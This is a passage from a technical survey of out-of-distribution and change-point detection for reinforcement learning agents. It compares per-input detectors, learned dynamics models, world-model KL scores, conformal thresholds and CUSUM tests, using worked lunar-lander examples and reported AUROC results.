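The delayed sensor from the earlier table is the clearest case of an anomaly that a per-input detector cannot catch. Suppose the readings arrive ten steps late from step 166 of a 500-step flight. The detector should raise its alarm somewhere in the remaining 334 steps, but 324 of the late readings are also in the clean record of those same steps, only in a different place. Any rule that scores readings one by one gives identical readings identical scores. Comparing the two sets of 334 scores, the AUROC must therefore lie between

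$$\frac{324^2}{2\cdot 334^2} \approx 0.47 \quad\text{and}\quad 1-\frac{324^2}{2\cdot 334^2}\approx 0.53,$$

however clever the rule is. Mittag and colleagues measured 0.504 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.509 for the density estimate and 0.507 for an autoencoder.

Mittag and colleagues also tested a less extreme case, in which they shuffled some of the lander's readings over time so that each one kept its normal range but no longer matched the others. The same three detectors picked up a weak signal, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.66. A simple network that predicted the next state reached 0.90.

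This argument has two weaknesses. First, the delay in these tests is artificial, because the benchmark alters the recorded readings after the flight and leaves the actions unchanged. A real delay would reach the policy, which would correct the craft's tilt too late and probably start to swing. The swinging might take the craft to states that any of these detectors would flag, but the flight would already be in trouble by then. Second, what counts as one input is a choice. The Mahalanobis detector in OOD-RL-Bench can take a whole transition (the reading, the command and the next reading) as its input, and a delay does show up there. But a detector that does this has begun to model how the environment responds to actions, which no image detector needs to do.

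### An early benchmark

Despite these differences, much of the early work carried methods over directly. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used three standard tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart (Cartpole), swinging up a hinged rod (Pendulum), and playing the video game Pong from images. For the first two, they changed one physics parameter at a time, sometimes drastically. Cartpole's gravity, for example, ranged from a tenth to ten times its normal value. For Pong, they corrupted the images with random noise, blur and coarse pixels, using a software package from object detection research. They evaluated detectors on the altered versions in which the trained agent failed.

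Their three detectors come from supervised learning and estimate epistemic uncertainty. *Monte Carlo dropout* runs the same input through a network several times, switching off a random set of units each time. *DropConnect* does the same with individual connections. The third is an ensemble of networks that start from different random weights. In each case the anomaly score is how much the outputs vary. These scores depend on the agent's own networks, like the methods covered in a later section, but they treat every observation separately, as the classic image detectors do.

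The paper's headline figures are the best AUROC from repeated runs, and its appendix gives the averages:

| Task and change | Detector | Best of five runs | Mean of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, pole four times as long | Ensemble | 0.993 | 0.883 |
| Cartpole, gravity eight times as strong | DropConnect | 0.992 | 0.824 |
| Cartpole, a quarter of the normal force | Dropout | 0.780 | 0.712 |
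| Pendulum, gravity five times as strong | Dropout | 0.727 | 0.661 |
| Pendulum, rod five times as long | DropConnect | 0.726 | 0.636 |

The averages are more reliable than single runs. With gravity at eight times its normal strength, the five DropConnect runs ranged from 0.693 to 0.992, so a designer who trained only one detector could have ended up with a good one or a poor one. Even the averages may overstate how well the methods work, since the tables list only some of the altered versions. On Pong, DropConnect averaged 0.815 under the strongest random noise, and the best ensemble run on blurred images reached 0.910. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that ensembles did best overall, although dropout beat them on Pendulum. In their plot of dropout on the unaltered Pendulum, the score also exceeds the threshold through much of the middle of the episode, which is the kind of sustained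 false alarm described above.

In Cartpole, the agent's readings do not include gravity or the length of the pole, and the score depends only on the readings. A change in physics can therefore affect the score only by taking the cart and pole to different states. The detectors picked up this effect, which was big because the changes in physics were large. Gravity 10% above normal would be a much harder test.

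### The charge of disguised pattern recognition

Müller and colleagues reviewed the field in 2022 and concluded that most existing work was traditional anomaly detection "in disguise", with reinforcement learning merely supplying the data. Their main example was the detector of Zhang and colleagues, which they saw as an ordinary anomaly detector run on a table of feature vectors. They criticized two other methods for the same reason: a detector that used the spread of the policy's action probabilities, and a test that turned the agent's images upside down.

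They object to the test anomalies as much as to the methods. Random noise is easy to simulate, so a designer can train the policy to tolerate it and may not need to detect it. They consider adversarial noise unrealistic because it assumes an attacker who can both alter the observations and compute gradients through the agent's network. Frames from a different game look so different that an off-the-shelf vision model could probably pick them out. They ask for anomalies that belong to the environment and that nobody could have listed beforehand, such as road workers or unfamiliar traffic signs appearing in front of a self-driving car. They accept that this will make tests less general, since such anomalies differ between applications.

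Müller and colleagues do not discuss the benchmark by Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, but its corrupted Pong images fit their criticism exactly. The changed physics fits less well, because its effect came through the agent's own behaviour. The evidence on whether the problems were easy is mixed. The plain Mahalanobis detector did no better than guessing on several of the supposedly obvious frames from other games. This suggests that a detector built on an agent's internal features can miss what a vision model would notice, perhaps because the agent's network learned only what it needed to choose actions. It does not refute Müller and colleagues, who had vision models in mind.

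### Where one input at a time is enough

The best argument for using these detectors on agents is that many faults shift the observations. Suppose the lander's eight readings were independent and Gaussian, and a fault moved each by two standard deviations. Before the fault, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a step averages 8 and exceeds 15.5 only one time in twenty. After the fault, it averages 40. A detector can notice this change without any history or model of the dynamics. When Mittag and colleagues shifted and widened the distribution of the real readings in OOD-RL-Bench, the density estimate reached an AUROC of 0.997 and raised its alarm immediately.

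These detectors also need very little compute. In the later comparison, Mittag and colleagues fitted the Mahalanobis detector in about three thousandths of a second, compared with 44 seconds for an ensemble of dynamics models. Its performance depended heavily on the task, with an average AUROC of 0.959 on Humanoid, a simulated walking body, and 0.645 on Acrobot, a two-part arm that has to swing itself upright. A plausible reason is that a steady walk keeps the body in a narrow range of postures, so departures stand out, while the arm passes through much of its range in normal use. The averages probably favour per-input detectors, since three of the four anomalies they cover corrupted the readings directly.

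Scoring single states also covers the rare gust, which a detector of odd transitions may miss. Mittag and colleagues combined the two approaches by adding a term for unfamiliar states and actions to a transition detector. The AUROC did not improve, and alarms came nearly five steps later. But all of their anomalies interfered with the readings, the commands or the movements. None put the agent in an unfamiliar place, which is the case the extra term was meant to detect.

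## Comparing what happened with what a learned model of the dynamics predicted

A detector can catch a delayed sensor only by comparing each reading with the previous one and the command sent between them. A common way to do this is to train a separate network, called a *dynamics model*, on transitions from clean episodes. The network predicts the next state from the current state and action. During a new flight, the detector compares each prediction with the state that actually follows and turns the difference into a score.

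Suppose the model predicts a next velocity of 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the agent observes 1.05. The observation is (1.05 − 1.00)/0.02 = 2.5 standard deviations from the prediction. If the errors follow a bell curve, an error at least this large occurs on about 1.2% of steps even when nothing has changed, or roughly six times in a 500-step flight. One such step is therefore weak evidence of novelty, but ten in a row would be hard to explain by chance. If the model had predicted a standard deviation of 0.10, the same error would be only 0.5 standard deviations, which is ordinary.

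### Why disagreement among models misses a change in gravity

Disagreement within an ensemble, a common estimate of epistemic uncertainty, offers another score. For five dynamics models $f_1,\dots,f_5$ trained on clean flights, the disagreement $D_t$ and the prediction error $E_t$ are

$$D_t = \operatorname{sd}_i\, f_i(s_t,a_t), \qquad E_t = \big|\,s_{t+1}-\bar f(s_t,a_t)\,\big|,$$

where $\bar f$ is the average of the five predictions. Only $E_t$ depends on the observed next state $s_{t+1}$.

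When a lander is coasting in a familiar position, the five networks predict changes in its vertical velocity reading of −0.0266, −0.0267, −0.0267, −0.0267 and −0.0268, so their disagreement is about 0.00006. If gravity then rises from 10 to 12, the networks still receive the same state and action, so their predictions and disagreement stay the same. But the velocity reading now changes by −0.0320, so the prediction error rises from almost zero to 0.0053. Disagreement can reveal the change in gravity later, if the stronger gravity carries the craft somewhere unfamiliar.

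Mittag and colleagues tested both scores, the disagreement among networks and the prediction error of a single network, on the lander with every movement enlarged by a constant factor. Disagreement had an AUROC of 0.536, barely better than guessing, while prediction error had 0.686. On Acrobot, the same kind of fault gave 0.587 for disagreement and 0.868 for prediction error. The gap was smaller for faults that corrupted the readings directly, because a badly corrupted reading is an unfamiliar input and the networks disagree about it.

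Disagreement still has one advantage over prediction error, because a detector can compute it before the agent acts rather than one step later. A system could therefore check several candidate actions and avoid those for which the networks' predictions differ widely.

### Sampling possible next states

The best-known detector based on prediction error is the Probabilistic Ensemble Dynamics Model, or PEDM, which Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced to find severe changes to the decision process. It works in four steps:

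1. Draw a separate random sample of the clean transitions, with replacement, for each network in the ensemble.
2. Train each network to output a probability distribution over the next state, given the current state and action.
3. At each step of a new episode, draw several candidate next states from each network's distribution.
4. Measure how far each candidate lies from the observed next state, and use the smallest distance as the score.

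The smallest distance works better than the average when the environment is random. Suppose a burn of the lander's main engine is equally likely to change the vertical velocity reading by any amount between −0.01 and +0.04, the model has learned this range perfectly, and the detector draws 40 candidates. On a normal burn, the average distance to a candidate is about 0.017, while the nearest candidate is about 0.0006 away. When the craft coasts under stronger gravity, all 40 candidates are off by 0.005. An average-distance score rates the normal burn as more than three times as anomalous as the change in gravity, while a nearest-candidate score correctly rates the change in gravity as more anomalous.

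Under this rule, uncertainty can lower the score, even though it should count as evidence of novelty. Where the networks have little data, their candidates may scatter widely, and one may land near an abnormal outcome by chance.

In the 2023 comparison, PEDM beat baselines from related fields. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, list its test environments. They were the tasks of Danesh and Fern, plus versions of CartPole, the running robot HalfCheetah, and the robot-arm tasks Pusher and Reacher with changes such as different gravity or body mass. Later tests put PEDM through other changes, with very different results:

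| Task | Change | Tested by | AUROC of PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Altered gravity, wind or turbulence, or random disturbance of the actions | Prashant and colleagues | 0.648 |
| LunarLander | Movements enlarged | Mittag and colleagues | 0.790 |
| LunarLander | Three kinds of corrupted reading and a stuck engine | Mittag and colleagues | 0.885 |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | Scaled torque or random disturbance of the actions | Prashant and colleagues | 0.799 |
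| Ant | Three kinds of corrupted reading and stuck joints | Mittag and colleagues | 0.961 |
| Robot arm | Box twice as large in each dimension | Haider and colleagues | 0.99 |
| Robot arm | Box replaced by a sphere | Haider and colleagues | 0.98 |

The spread in PEDM's scores reflects differences between the tests more than it reflects the method. A bigger box changes the readings from the first step, whereas a slightly different wind takes time to affect them noticeably. The tests also label anomalies differently. In the robot-arm tests, Haider and colleagues counted every step of an altered episode as anomalous, even though a box twenty times heavier changes nothing until the gripper touches it. This probably lowered PEDM's score on that change, which was 0.78.

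Also in 2023, Gardille and Ahmad's *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System* applied a learned transition model to CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. They report that the model detected subtle changes in dynamics with few false positives, but the evaluation was preliminary.

### Forecasting further ahead

Some faults barely affect a single step. Suppose a sensor reading drifts upwards by 0.001 per step, and normal variation from one step to the next is 0.01. The drift is a tenth of the variation, so a one-step prediction will miss it. Over 20 steps the drift adds up to 0.02, while independent variation grows only with the square root of the number of steps, to about 0.045. The drift is then almost half the size of the variation, which makes it easier to detect, though it is still small.

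Danesh and Fern's detector can forecast this far. For each reading they train an *implicit quantile network*, which takes a number between 0 and 1 as an extra input. Given 0.5, it outputs the median of the next reading, and given 0.9, the value that the next reading stays below 90% of the time. Choosing this number at random therefore produces a random draw from the predicted distribution. The network is also *recurrent*, meaning it carries a memory of earlier readings from step to step.

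To forecast 20 steps ahead, the detector samples the next reading, feeds it back in as input, and repeats. Small mistakes can build up, so during training the network receives a mixture of real readings and its own samples. Five networks each produce eight forecasts, and the score is the average distance from these 40 forecasts to the actual reading. This is the average rule from the engine example, so ordinary randomness raises the score.

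Danesh and Fern compared forecast horizons of 1, 10 and 20 steps on seven simulated tasks. Averaged over all faults, the horizon made little difference. Longer forecasts clearly helped detect a sensor whose noise grew slowly, but they made it harder to detect a sensor dropping to zero, because they spread the score for a sudden event over time. One-step forecasts were slightly better at detecting changed dynamics. Prashant and colleagues found that training their model to connect states two steps apart made detection more accurate but slower.

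Danesh and Fern argue that a 20-step horizon must delay the alarm by at least 20 steps. This does not follow from their definition of the score, which can rise immediately because a forecast made 20 steps earlier is ready when the first faulty reading arrives. In practice, their delays did grow by roughly the length of the horizon, so the longer forecasts did not help.

Their other experiments support the design more clearly. Removing the recurrent memory lowered AUROC at one step from 0.890 to 0.783 on Acrobot and from 0.865 to 0.798 on Ant, even with a window of past readings as input. Using one network instead of five lowered it from 0.860 to 0.822 on the lander. The full detector did much better on sensor faults than on changed dynamics, with AUROCs on the lander of 1.000 for faults and 0.819 for changed dynamics. These figures are not matched for time, so drift may have inflated them.

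False alarms were the larger problem. They occurred on 7% to 8% of clean steps on the lander and around 10% on most other tasks. Danesh and Fern call for improvements by orders of magnitude before practical use.

Scoring each step separately is a poor way to detect noise that is correlated in time, even when the forecast is good. Nasvytis and colleagues designed a different kind of detector for this noise.

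### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Prashant and colleagues claim a guaranteed rate of detection, which is a stronger claim than a good AUROC. Their model is a *conditional variational autoencoder*, which, unlike an ordinary autoencoder, also receives a label indicating the kind of input. Here the input is the next state and the label is the current state. The network should reconstruct a next state badly if it rarely followed the current one in training. This is not strictly prediction, because the network reconstructs the next state from a compressed version of it, and so may reconstruct even an abnormal one well.

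The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a method that compares a new score with the ranked scores of known examples. Prashant and colleagues run the agent in the training environment for $M$ steps, record the reconstruction errors of five autoencoders, and sort all $5M$ errors. The user chooses $\delta$, and the threshold is the error a fraction $\delta$ of the way up the sorted list. The detector raises an alarm when all five errors for a transition reach the threshold. Prashant and colleagues claim that it will catch at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of anomalies.

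With $\delta = 0.05$, only 5% of clean errors lie below the threshold, so a single autoencoder would raise an alarm on about 95% of clean steps. It would also catch 95% of anomalies that look exactly like clean steps, because it raises alarms almost all the time. Requiring all five errors to reach the threshold reduces false alarms. If the errors were independent, the false alarm rate would fall to $0.95^5$, or about 77%, but the detection rate for these anomalies would also fall to 77%, below the promised 95%.

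The calibration data contain no anomalies, so the detection guarantee holds only for anomalies that raise the errors far enough. The ranking can limit the share of clean steps that raise an alarm to at most about $1-\delta$. To keep that share to no more than 5%, a designer would have to set $\delta = 0.95$, which would reduce the claimed detection rate to 5% as well. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate, and they use the ensemble to reduce false positives.

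Even the limit that conformal prediction places on false alarms in clean steps holds only if the calibration scores and the new score are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Prashant and colleagues calibrate on consecutive flight steps, whose errors resemble each other, so this assumption fails. Suppose the threshold should flag 5% of clean steps and is set from 1,000 steps. If the steps were independent, the true rate would typically be within about 0.7 percentage points of 5%. If errors stayed similar over runs of 25 steps, the 1,000 steps would be equivalent to about 40 independent ones, and the true rate would typically be off by about 3.4 points. Using five autoencoders does not fix this, since all five score the same transitions. Calibrating on the highest score of each clean flight, as described earlier, would restore the limit for whole flights.

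The detector still performed reasonably well. Prashant and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes, half of them unaltered, on each of four tasks. On altered environments, the detector's AUROC was 0.762 on the lander, 0.814 on Ant, 0.733 on Pendulum and 0.747 on CartPole, compared with 0.648, 0.799, 0.706 and 0.691 in their re-test of PEDM. AUROC measures how well the errors separate altered from clean conditions and does not depend on the guarantee.

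### When a large error means only that the step is hard

The main objection to all of these detectors is that a large error can have several causes. Mittag and colleagues point out that it may come from an abnormal transition, but also from a step with several normal outcomes, a network too small to learn the dynamics, or an action whose effects are hard to learn. For example, a lander's leg that touches down at a slightly different angle can bounce, slide or stop. The prediction error may therefore be large even on a good landing, and a detector could raise false alarms when interrupting the policy is most dangerous.

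Predicting a distribution only partly solves the problem, and how much it helps depends on the fault. Averaged over three kinds of corrupted reading and a stuck engine, a single network that did not predict a distribution scored 0.888 on the lander, as good as PEDM's 0.885. When the lander's movements grew by a constant factor, PEDM scored 0.790 and the single network 0.686. The corrupted readings probably produced errors large enough to stand out from the engine's randomness, while the altered movements did not.

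Mittag and colleagues took a different approach in a detector called Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility (ACTI), which uses two small networks. The forward network predicts the change from the current state to the next, given the action. The backward network predicts the step back from the next state, given the same action. If a touchdown is hard to predict in both directions, subtracting one difficulty from the other should leave only what is abnormal. The idea comes from the physics of time reversal, although they do not claim that the score measures a physical quantity.

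The detector first turns each network's error into a log-likelihood, which is high when the observed change fits the prediction, and takes the difference:

$$i_t = \log q_{\text{f}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) - \log q_{\text{r}}(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t).$$

It then compares $i_t$ with the mean $\mu(t)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(t)$ of the same quantity at the same time step in clean episodes:

$$z_t = \frac{|i_t-\mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}.$$

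If $i_t$ is 2.4 at step 300, and clean episodes have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4 there, then $z_t$ is 3. The final score is the average of the last 20 values of $z_t$. On the video game Breakout, the absolute difference gave an AUROC of 0.922, while the raw difference gave 0.491 and its negative gave 0.548, so faults evidently moved the difference in both directions.

Mittag and colleagues then changed one part of the detector at a time, using ten separately trained policies for each of six tasks:

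| Change to the detector | Effect on AUROC | Effect on detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| Give both networks the action | +0.010 | 6.4 steps shorter |
| Calibrate separately at each time step | +0.009 | 16.4 steps shorter |
| Average 20 scores instead of using the latest | +0.040 | 4.0 steps longer |
| Add the backward network to the forward one | −0.002, within chance | 2.2 steps longer |

The effects of calibration and averaging are for faults of medium severity, and the other two cover all severities.

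Adding the backward network, which gave the detector its name, made no detectable improvement over the forward network alone, and the backward network alone did about as well as the pair. Mittag and colleagues suggest that the two networks make related errors because they learn from the same transitions, and that calibration had already removed much of the shared difficulty. They recommend using only the forward network. It is still far faster than PEDM, since even the two-network version scores a transition in 1.7 microseconds, compared with 222 for PEDM.

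Giving the model the action also helped less than one might expect. In an early trial with a single policy and no matched-time comparison, the benefit appeared to be 0.09, nine times the final figure. A frozen policy mostly takes the same action in the same state, so a network can often infer the action from the state. This may be why the detectors of Danesh and Fern and of Prashant and colleagues work as well as they do, even though their models do not receive the action. The action should matter more for a more random policy.

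Calibrating by time step does not settle the objection, because the steps that are hard to predict do not always come at the same time. Suppose the error is normally 1 but jumps to 9 at touchdown, and two of 20 clean flights touch down at step 240. The mean error at that step is then 1.8 and the standard deviation is 2.4. A new flight that lands normally at step 240 scores 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, while a flight that is still coasting at that step, with a fault that triples its error to 3, scores 0.5. Calibrating by situation, for example by height above the ground or by the engine in use, would separate these cases better but would need more clean data for each situation.

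### World models learned from images

Some agents already contain a learned dynamics model, called a *world model*. It predicts what will happen after each action, often from camera or game images, and the agent uses it to practise without acting in the real environment. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) turns DreamerV2, a widely used world model, into a detector of permanent changes to the images or the dynamics.

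DreamerV2 summarises each moment in a short code $z$. It predicts a distribution over $z$ from its memory of the episode, then updates the distribution when it receives the new image. The detector measures the size of the update with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, which is zero when they are identical. A large divergence means that the model predicted the new image poorly.

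This score would normally need a threshold. Zollicoffer and colleagues derive one from the model itself. Let $q$ be the updated distribution, based on both memory and image. They compare it with what the model predicts from memory alone, from the image alone and from neither, and treat a step as normal when

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{memory}}) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{neither}}) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{image}}).$$

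Suppose the divergences on a normal step are 1 for memory, 4 for the image and 10 for neither. The condition holds, since 1 is less than 10 − 4 = 6. If the cars in a game then become invisible, the model's prediction from memory still includes cars, and the model interprets an image without them poorly, so the divergences become 8, 7 and 10. The condition fails, because 8 is more than 10 − 7 = 3, and the detector raises an alarm.

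Zollicoffer and colleagues tested their detector on four Atari games, four simulated robot tasks and a small grid world. Its false-positive rate, presumably per step, was at most 1% in every unaltered environment. The baseline, adapted from Danesh and Fern's detector, averaged 31% on the Atari games and 28% on the robot tasks. Danesh and Fern designed their detector for inputs of only a few readings, so images put it at a disadvantage. In the game Freeway, the new detector detected invisible cars immediately, with an AUROC of at least 0.99.

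Slower and subtler changes gave weaker results. When the simulated joints of a four-legged robot had more or less damping than usual, the AUROC was about 0.51 and the alarm came after 90 to 113 steps. With low noise in a walking task, the AUROC was 0.573, compared with 0.883 for the baseline. The method also depends on the type of world model. With a transformer world model, the AUROC for Freeway's invisible cars was 0.771. The KL version cannot run on diffusion models that generate images directly.

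Zollicoffer and colleagues argue that tuning a threshold requires some idea of which anomalies to expect. This is true of how they tuned the baseline, but a designer can also set a threshold from clean episodes alone. The built-in threshold saves that work, though it doesn't let an operator choose how many false alarms to accept.

A planner that searches for good actions inside a learned world model may choose a plan in a region where the model is wrong. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) adds novelty detection to such a planner and reports significant benefits.

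### Unfamiliar states with predictable transitions

A detector based on prediction error can mistake an unfamiliar state for a change in dynamics if the learned model extrapolates poorly to that state, and can miss the state altogether if the model extrapolates well.

Zollicoffer and colleagues describe false alarms caused by a gap in the training data. In their grid world, the agent always walked through a door from left to right during training, so the world model never learned what the back of the door looked like. The detector was meant to detect a goal that no longer worked, but it mostly raised its alarm when the agent saw the back of the door, even though the door's physics had not changed. Only 49% of its decisions were correct. When they trained the agent from both sides of the map, the figure rose to 91%.

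Prediction error can also miss a novel state. Suppose the rare gust carries the lander far to the right of every clean flight. When coasting, the lander loses vertical velocity at the same rate there as above the pad. A dynamics model that has learned this rule predicts every step correctly, so its error stays at its usual level while the lander is in the air. Disagreement among several models may not help either, because they can all learn the same rule and extend it in the same way.

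The robot arm results give some evidence of this. PEDM, a next-state detector, did worse than the detector based on distance to familiar states when the box started near the edge of the table. Haider and colleagues attribute this to the dynamics staying fairly predictable. The distance detector also warned in time in 92% of the episodes where the arm dropped the box, compared with 75% for PEDM. But there were only 12 such episodes, and the distance detector's false-positive rate was 86%, compared with 52% for PEDM.

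An unfamiliar state can be harmful even when its physics are predictable, because the dynamics model does not choose the lander's actions. A different network chooses them, and its training may have included few positions so far from the pad. A correct forecast of the craft's fall does not improve that network's choice of engine.

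## Statistical tests for a change during an episode

Mittag and colleagues averaged the last 20 scores, which uses some of the evidence that builds up after a lasting change. But no fixed window length suits every fault, because a large fault can be detected in fewer steps than a small one. Statisticians call the general problem *quickest change detection*. The aim is to raise an alarm as soon as possible after a change while keeping the average time between false alarms above a chosen length.

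Let $p_0$ be the distribution of a reading in normal conditions and $p_1$ its distribution after the change. The *log-likelihood ratio* of a reading $x_t$ is

$$L_t = \log \frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}.$$

A reading's log-likelihood ratio is positive when the reading fits the changed conditions better and negative when it fits the normal ones better. If readings are independent, the sum of their log-likelihood ratios measures the total evidence. Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* adds these ratios one at a time. It stops and decides "changed" when the sum reaches an upper boundary $a$, or "normal" when it falls to a lower boundary $-b$.

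The user chooses the boundaries based on acceptable error rates. Any record of readings that ends at the upper boundary is at least $e^a$ times as probable under $p_1$ as under $p_0$. The probabilities of all such records add up to at most 1 under $p_1$, so they add up to at most $e^{-a}$ under $p_0$. Setting $a$ to 4.6 therefore limits false alarms to about 1%. The same argument with the two distributions swapped gives $b$, which limits missed changes.

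Wald's test assumes that every reading comes from the same distribution, but a fault usually begins partway through a flight. During the clean part, the sum drifts far below zero, and after the fault it would first have to climb back. The *cumulative sum* test, or CUSUM, which Aljaafari and colleagues credit to Page, avoids this by never letting the sum fall below zero:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + L_t), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

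The test raises an alarm when $W_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. At each step, $W_t$ is the largest sum of recent ratios over all possible starting points, so the test works even when the time of the change is unknown.

### How long an alarm takes

After the change, each step adds on average

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{p_1}[L_t] = \mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_0)$$

to the sum. The quantity $D$ is the information per step, measured in *nats* because the logarithm is natural. The sum has to climb from about zero to $h$, so the delay is roughly $h/D$. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection*, cite two classical results that make this useful. Lorden showed that a threshold of $h = \ln \eta$ keeps the average time between false alarms at $\eta$ steps or more. Lai showed that, as $\eta$ grows, no other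 test with the same limit on false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay.

Suppose a reading usually has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a fault raises its mean to 0.5. For Gaussian noise, $L_t = 0.5x_t - 0.125$. The readings 0.2, −0.4, 1.1 and 0.9 add −0.025, −0.325, 0.425 and 0.325, so $W_t$ takes the values 0, 0, 0.425 and 0.75. The information per step is $0.5^2/2 = 0.125$ nats. For one false alarm per 1,000 steps, the threshold is $\ln 1000 = 6.9$, and the expected delay is $6.9/0.125$, or about 55 steps.

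A test that judges each reading separately would need a cut-off of 3.09 to average one false alarm per 1,000 steps. After the fault, a reading exceeds 3.09 with probability 0.0048, so the first alarm comes after about 208 steps on average.

The comparison understates the advantage of CUSUM because the threshold $\ln \eta$ is higher than necessary. David Siegmund's more exact approximation gives about 14,000 steps between false alarms at a threshold of 6.9. Lowering the threshold to 4.3 would reduce that time to 1,000 steps and the delay to about 31.

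Learned alarm rules have so far not outperformed a well-chosen threshold. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Stopping in POMDPs* (2025) used Q-learning, the method behind the lander's policy, to learn when to raise the alarm. The learned rule's average cost was within 3% of CUSUM's with the best possible threshold, and in almost every run the rule was itself a threshold.

### When nobody knows what the change will be

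CUSUM requires $p_1$, but a designer rarely knows what a fault will look like. The designer can choose the smallest change worth detecting and tune the test for it. The test can still detect shifts of other sizes. By Siegmund's approximation, the test above, tuned for a shift of 0.5, detects a shift of 1.0 in about 19 steps and a shift of 0.3 in about 144. For shifts below 0.25, half the size it was tuned for, the sum tends to fall even after the change, so only chance fluctuations trigger an alarm.

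The same arithmetic leads to false alarms when the dynamics model is learned. Suppose nothing has changed, but the model's predictions are off by 0.3 standard deviations in the direction that the test monitors. CUSUM accumulates this error as if it were evidence of a fault, so it would raise a false alarm after about 144 steps on average instead of 14,000. The threshold $\ln \eta$ is therefore unreliable with a learned model, and it is safer to set the threshold from the highest score of each clean flight, as described earlier.

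A *generalised likelihood ratio* test avoids the guess by searching, at each step, over every possible starting point for the change and every changed model that differs from the normal one by at least a minimum amount. It uses the combination that fits the data best. This search takes a lot of computation when the model is a neural network, since each candidate would be a different network.

Alegre and colleagues use a cheaper substitute in a method called Model-Based RL Context Detection. For the unknown new conditions, they assume a model whose prediction always misses the actual reading by $\delta$ standard deviations. For one reading whose actual error under the current model is $z$ standard deviations, the log-likelihood ratio becomes

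$$L_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(z_t^2 - \delta^2).$$

With $\delta = 2$, an error of 3 adds 2.5 to the sum, and an ordinary error of 1 subtracts 1.5. The designer does not have to guess the direction of the change. However, the statistic is no longer a true likelihood ratio, because the imagined model changes with each observation, so Lorden's guarantee does not cover it. Alegre and colleagues set $h$ to 100, which would correspond to a false-alarm rate of about $10^{-43}$ per step if the guarantee applied.

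Their system also learns a dynamics model and a policy for each set of conditions, called a context. It switches to the stored policy when the evidence favours a known context, and starts a new model and policy when none fits. They tested it on HalfCheetah, changing the conditions by disabling or reversing joints, adding wind, and setting a new target speed. Even with a threshold of 100, alarms for most changes came within a few steps, so those changes must have added many nats of evidence per step. In a harder test, the conditions changed every 25 steps after initial training, and the total reward stayed close to that of an ideal agent that knew of each change immediately.

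The method never treated the wind as a new context. Alegre and colleagues explain that the wind hardly altered the transitions and that one policy worked in both conditions without much loss. This behaviour is sensible for an adaptive agent, but it counts as a missed detection for a monitor meant to report any change in dynamics. The method also requires a warm-up period in each new context, because a model trained on little data cannot supply a useful $p_0$. Alegre and colleagues argue that some warm-up is unavoidable, since no method can cope with conditions that change arbitrarily fast.

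Two papers from 2025 try to relax the need for known distributions. Chen, Banerjee and Tarokh (2025), in *Conditional Score Learning for Quickest Change Detection in Markov Transition Kernels*, train a network to estimate the gradient of the log transition probability, which is easier to learn in high dimensions than the probability itself. They prove limits on false alarms and delay for a CUSUM that uses the difference between the estimates for the dynamics before and after the change. Because it needs both estimates, the method presumably suits faults for which some example data exist. *Sequential Change Detection Under Markov Setup With Unknown Prechange And Postchange Distributions* (2025) covers the case where both distributions are unknown, but its analysis assumes a stationary process. A lander's descent is not stationary, because its height and speed change throughout.

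### How the policy affects the evidence

Readings from a flight are not independent, but the test still works if it uses the probability of each transition. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ and the transition probabilities. The policy is the same before and after the change, so its factors cancel in the ratio, leaving

$$L_t = \log\frac{P_1(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{P_0(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}.$$

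The policy nevertheless determines how fast the evidence grows. The information per step is now an average over the states and actions that the policy produces:

$$I_\pi = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(P_1(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,P_0(\cdot\mid s,a)\big),$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that the policy spends in state $s$ after the change. The delay is about $\ln\eta / I_\pi$.

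In the lander example, gravity rises from 10 to 12, which alters the velocity change at each step by 0.0053. Suppose the dynamics model's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.001 when the craft coasts and 0.0144 when the main engine fires. One coasting step then gives $(0.0053/0.001)^2/2$, or about 14 nats, which is enough to cross a threshold of 6.9 immediately. One step with the engine on gives about 0.07 nats, so a policy that always fired the engine would need about 100 steps. If the change affects only states and actions that the policy avoids, such as ice far from the pad, $I_\pi$ is zero and the test cannot detect the change however long it runs.

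The best policy for a task may therefore be poor for detecting a change in it. Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, measured this conflict in a simulated warehouse. Each day the agent orders stock, customers arrive, and unsold goods carry over. At some unknown time the pattern of demand changes. The agent sees only the stock left at the end of the day, so when everything sells, it cannot tell how much more customers wanted. Larger orders reveal more about demand but cost more to store.

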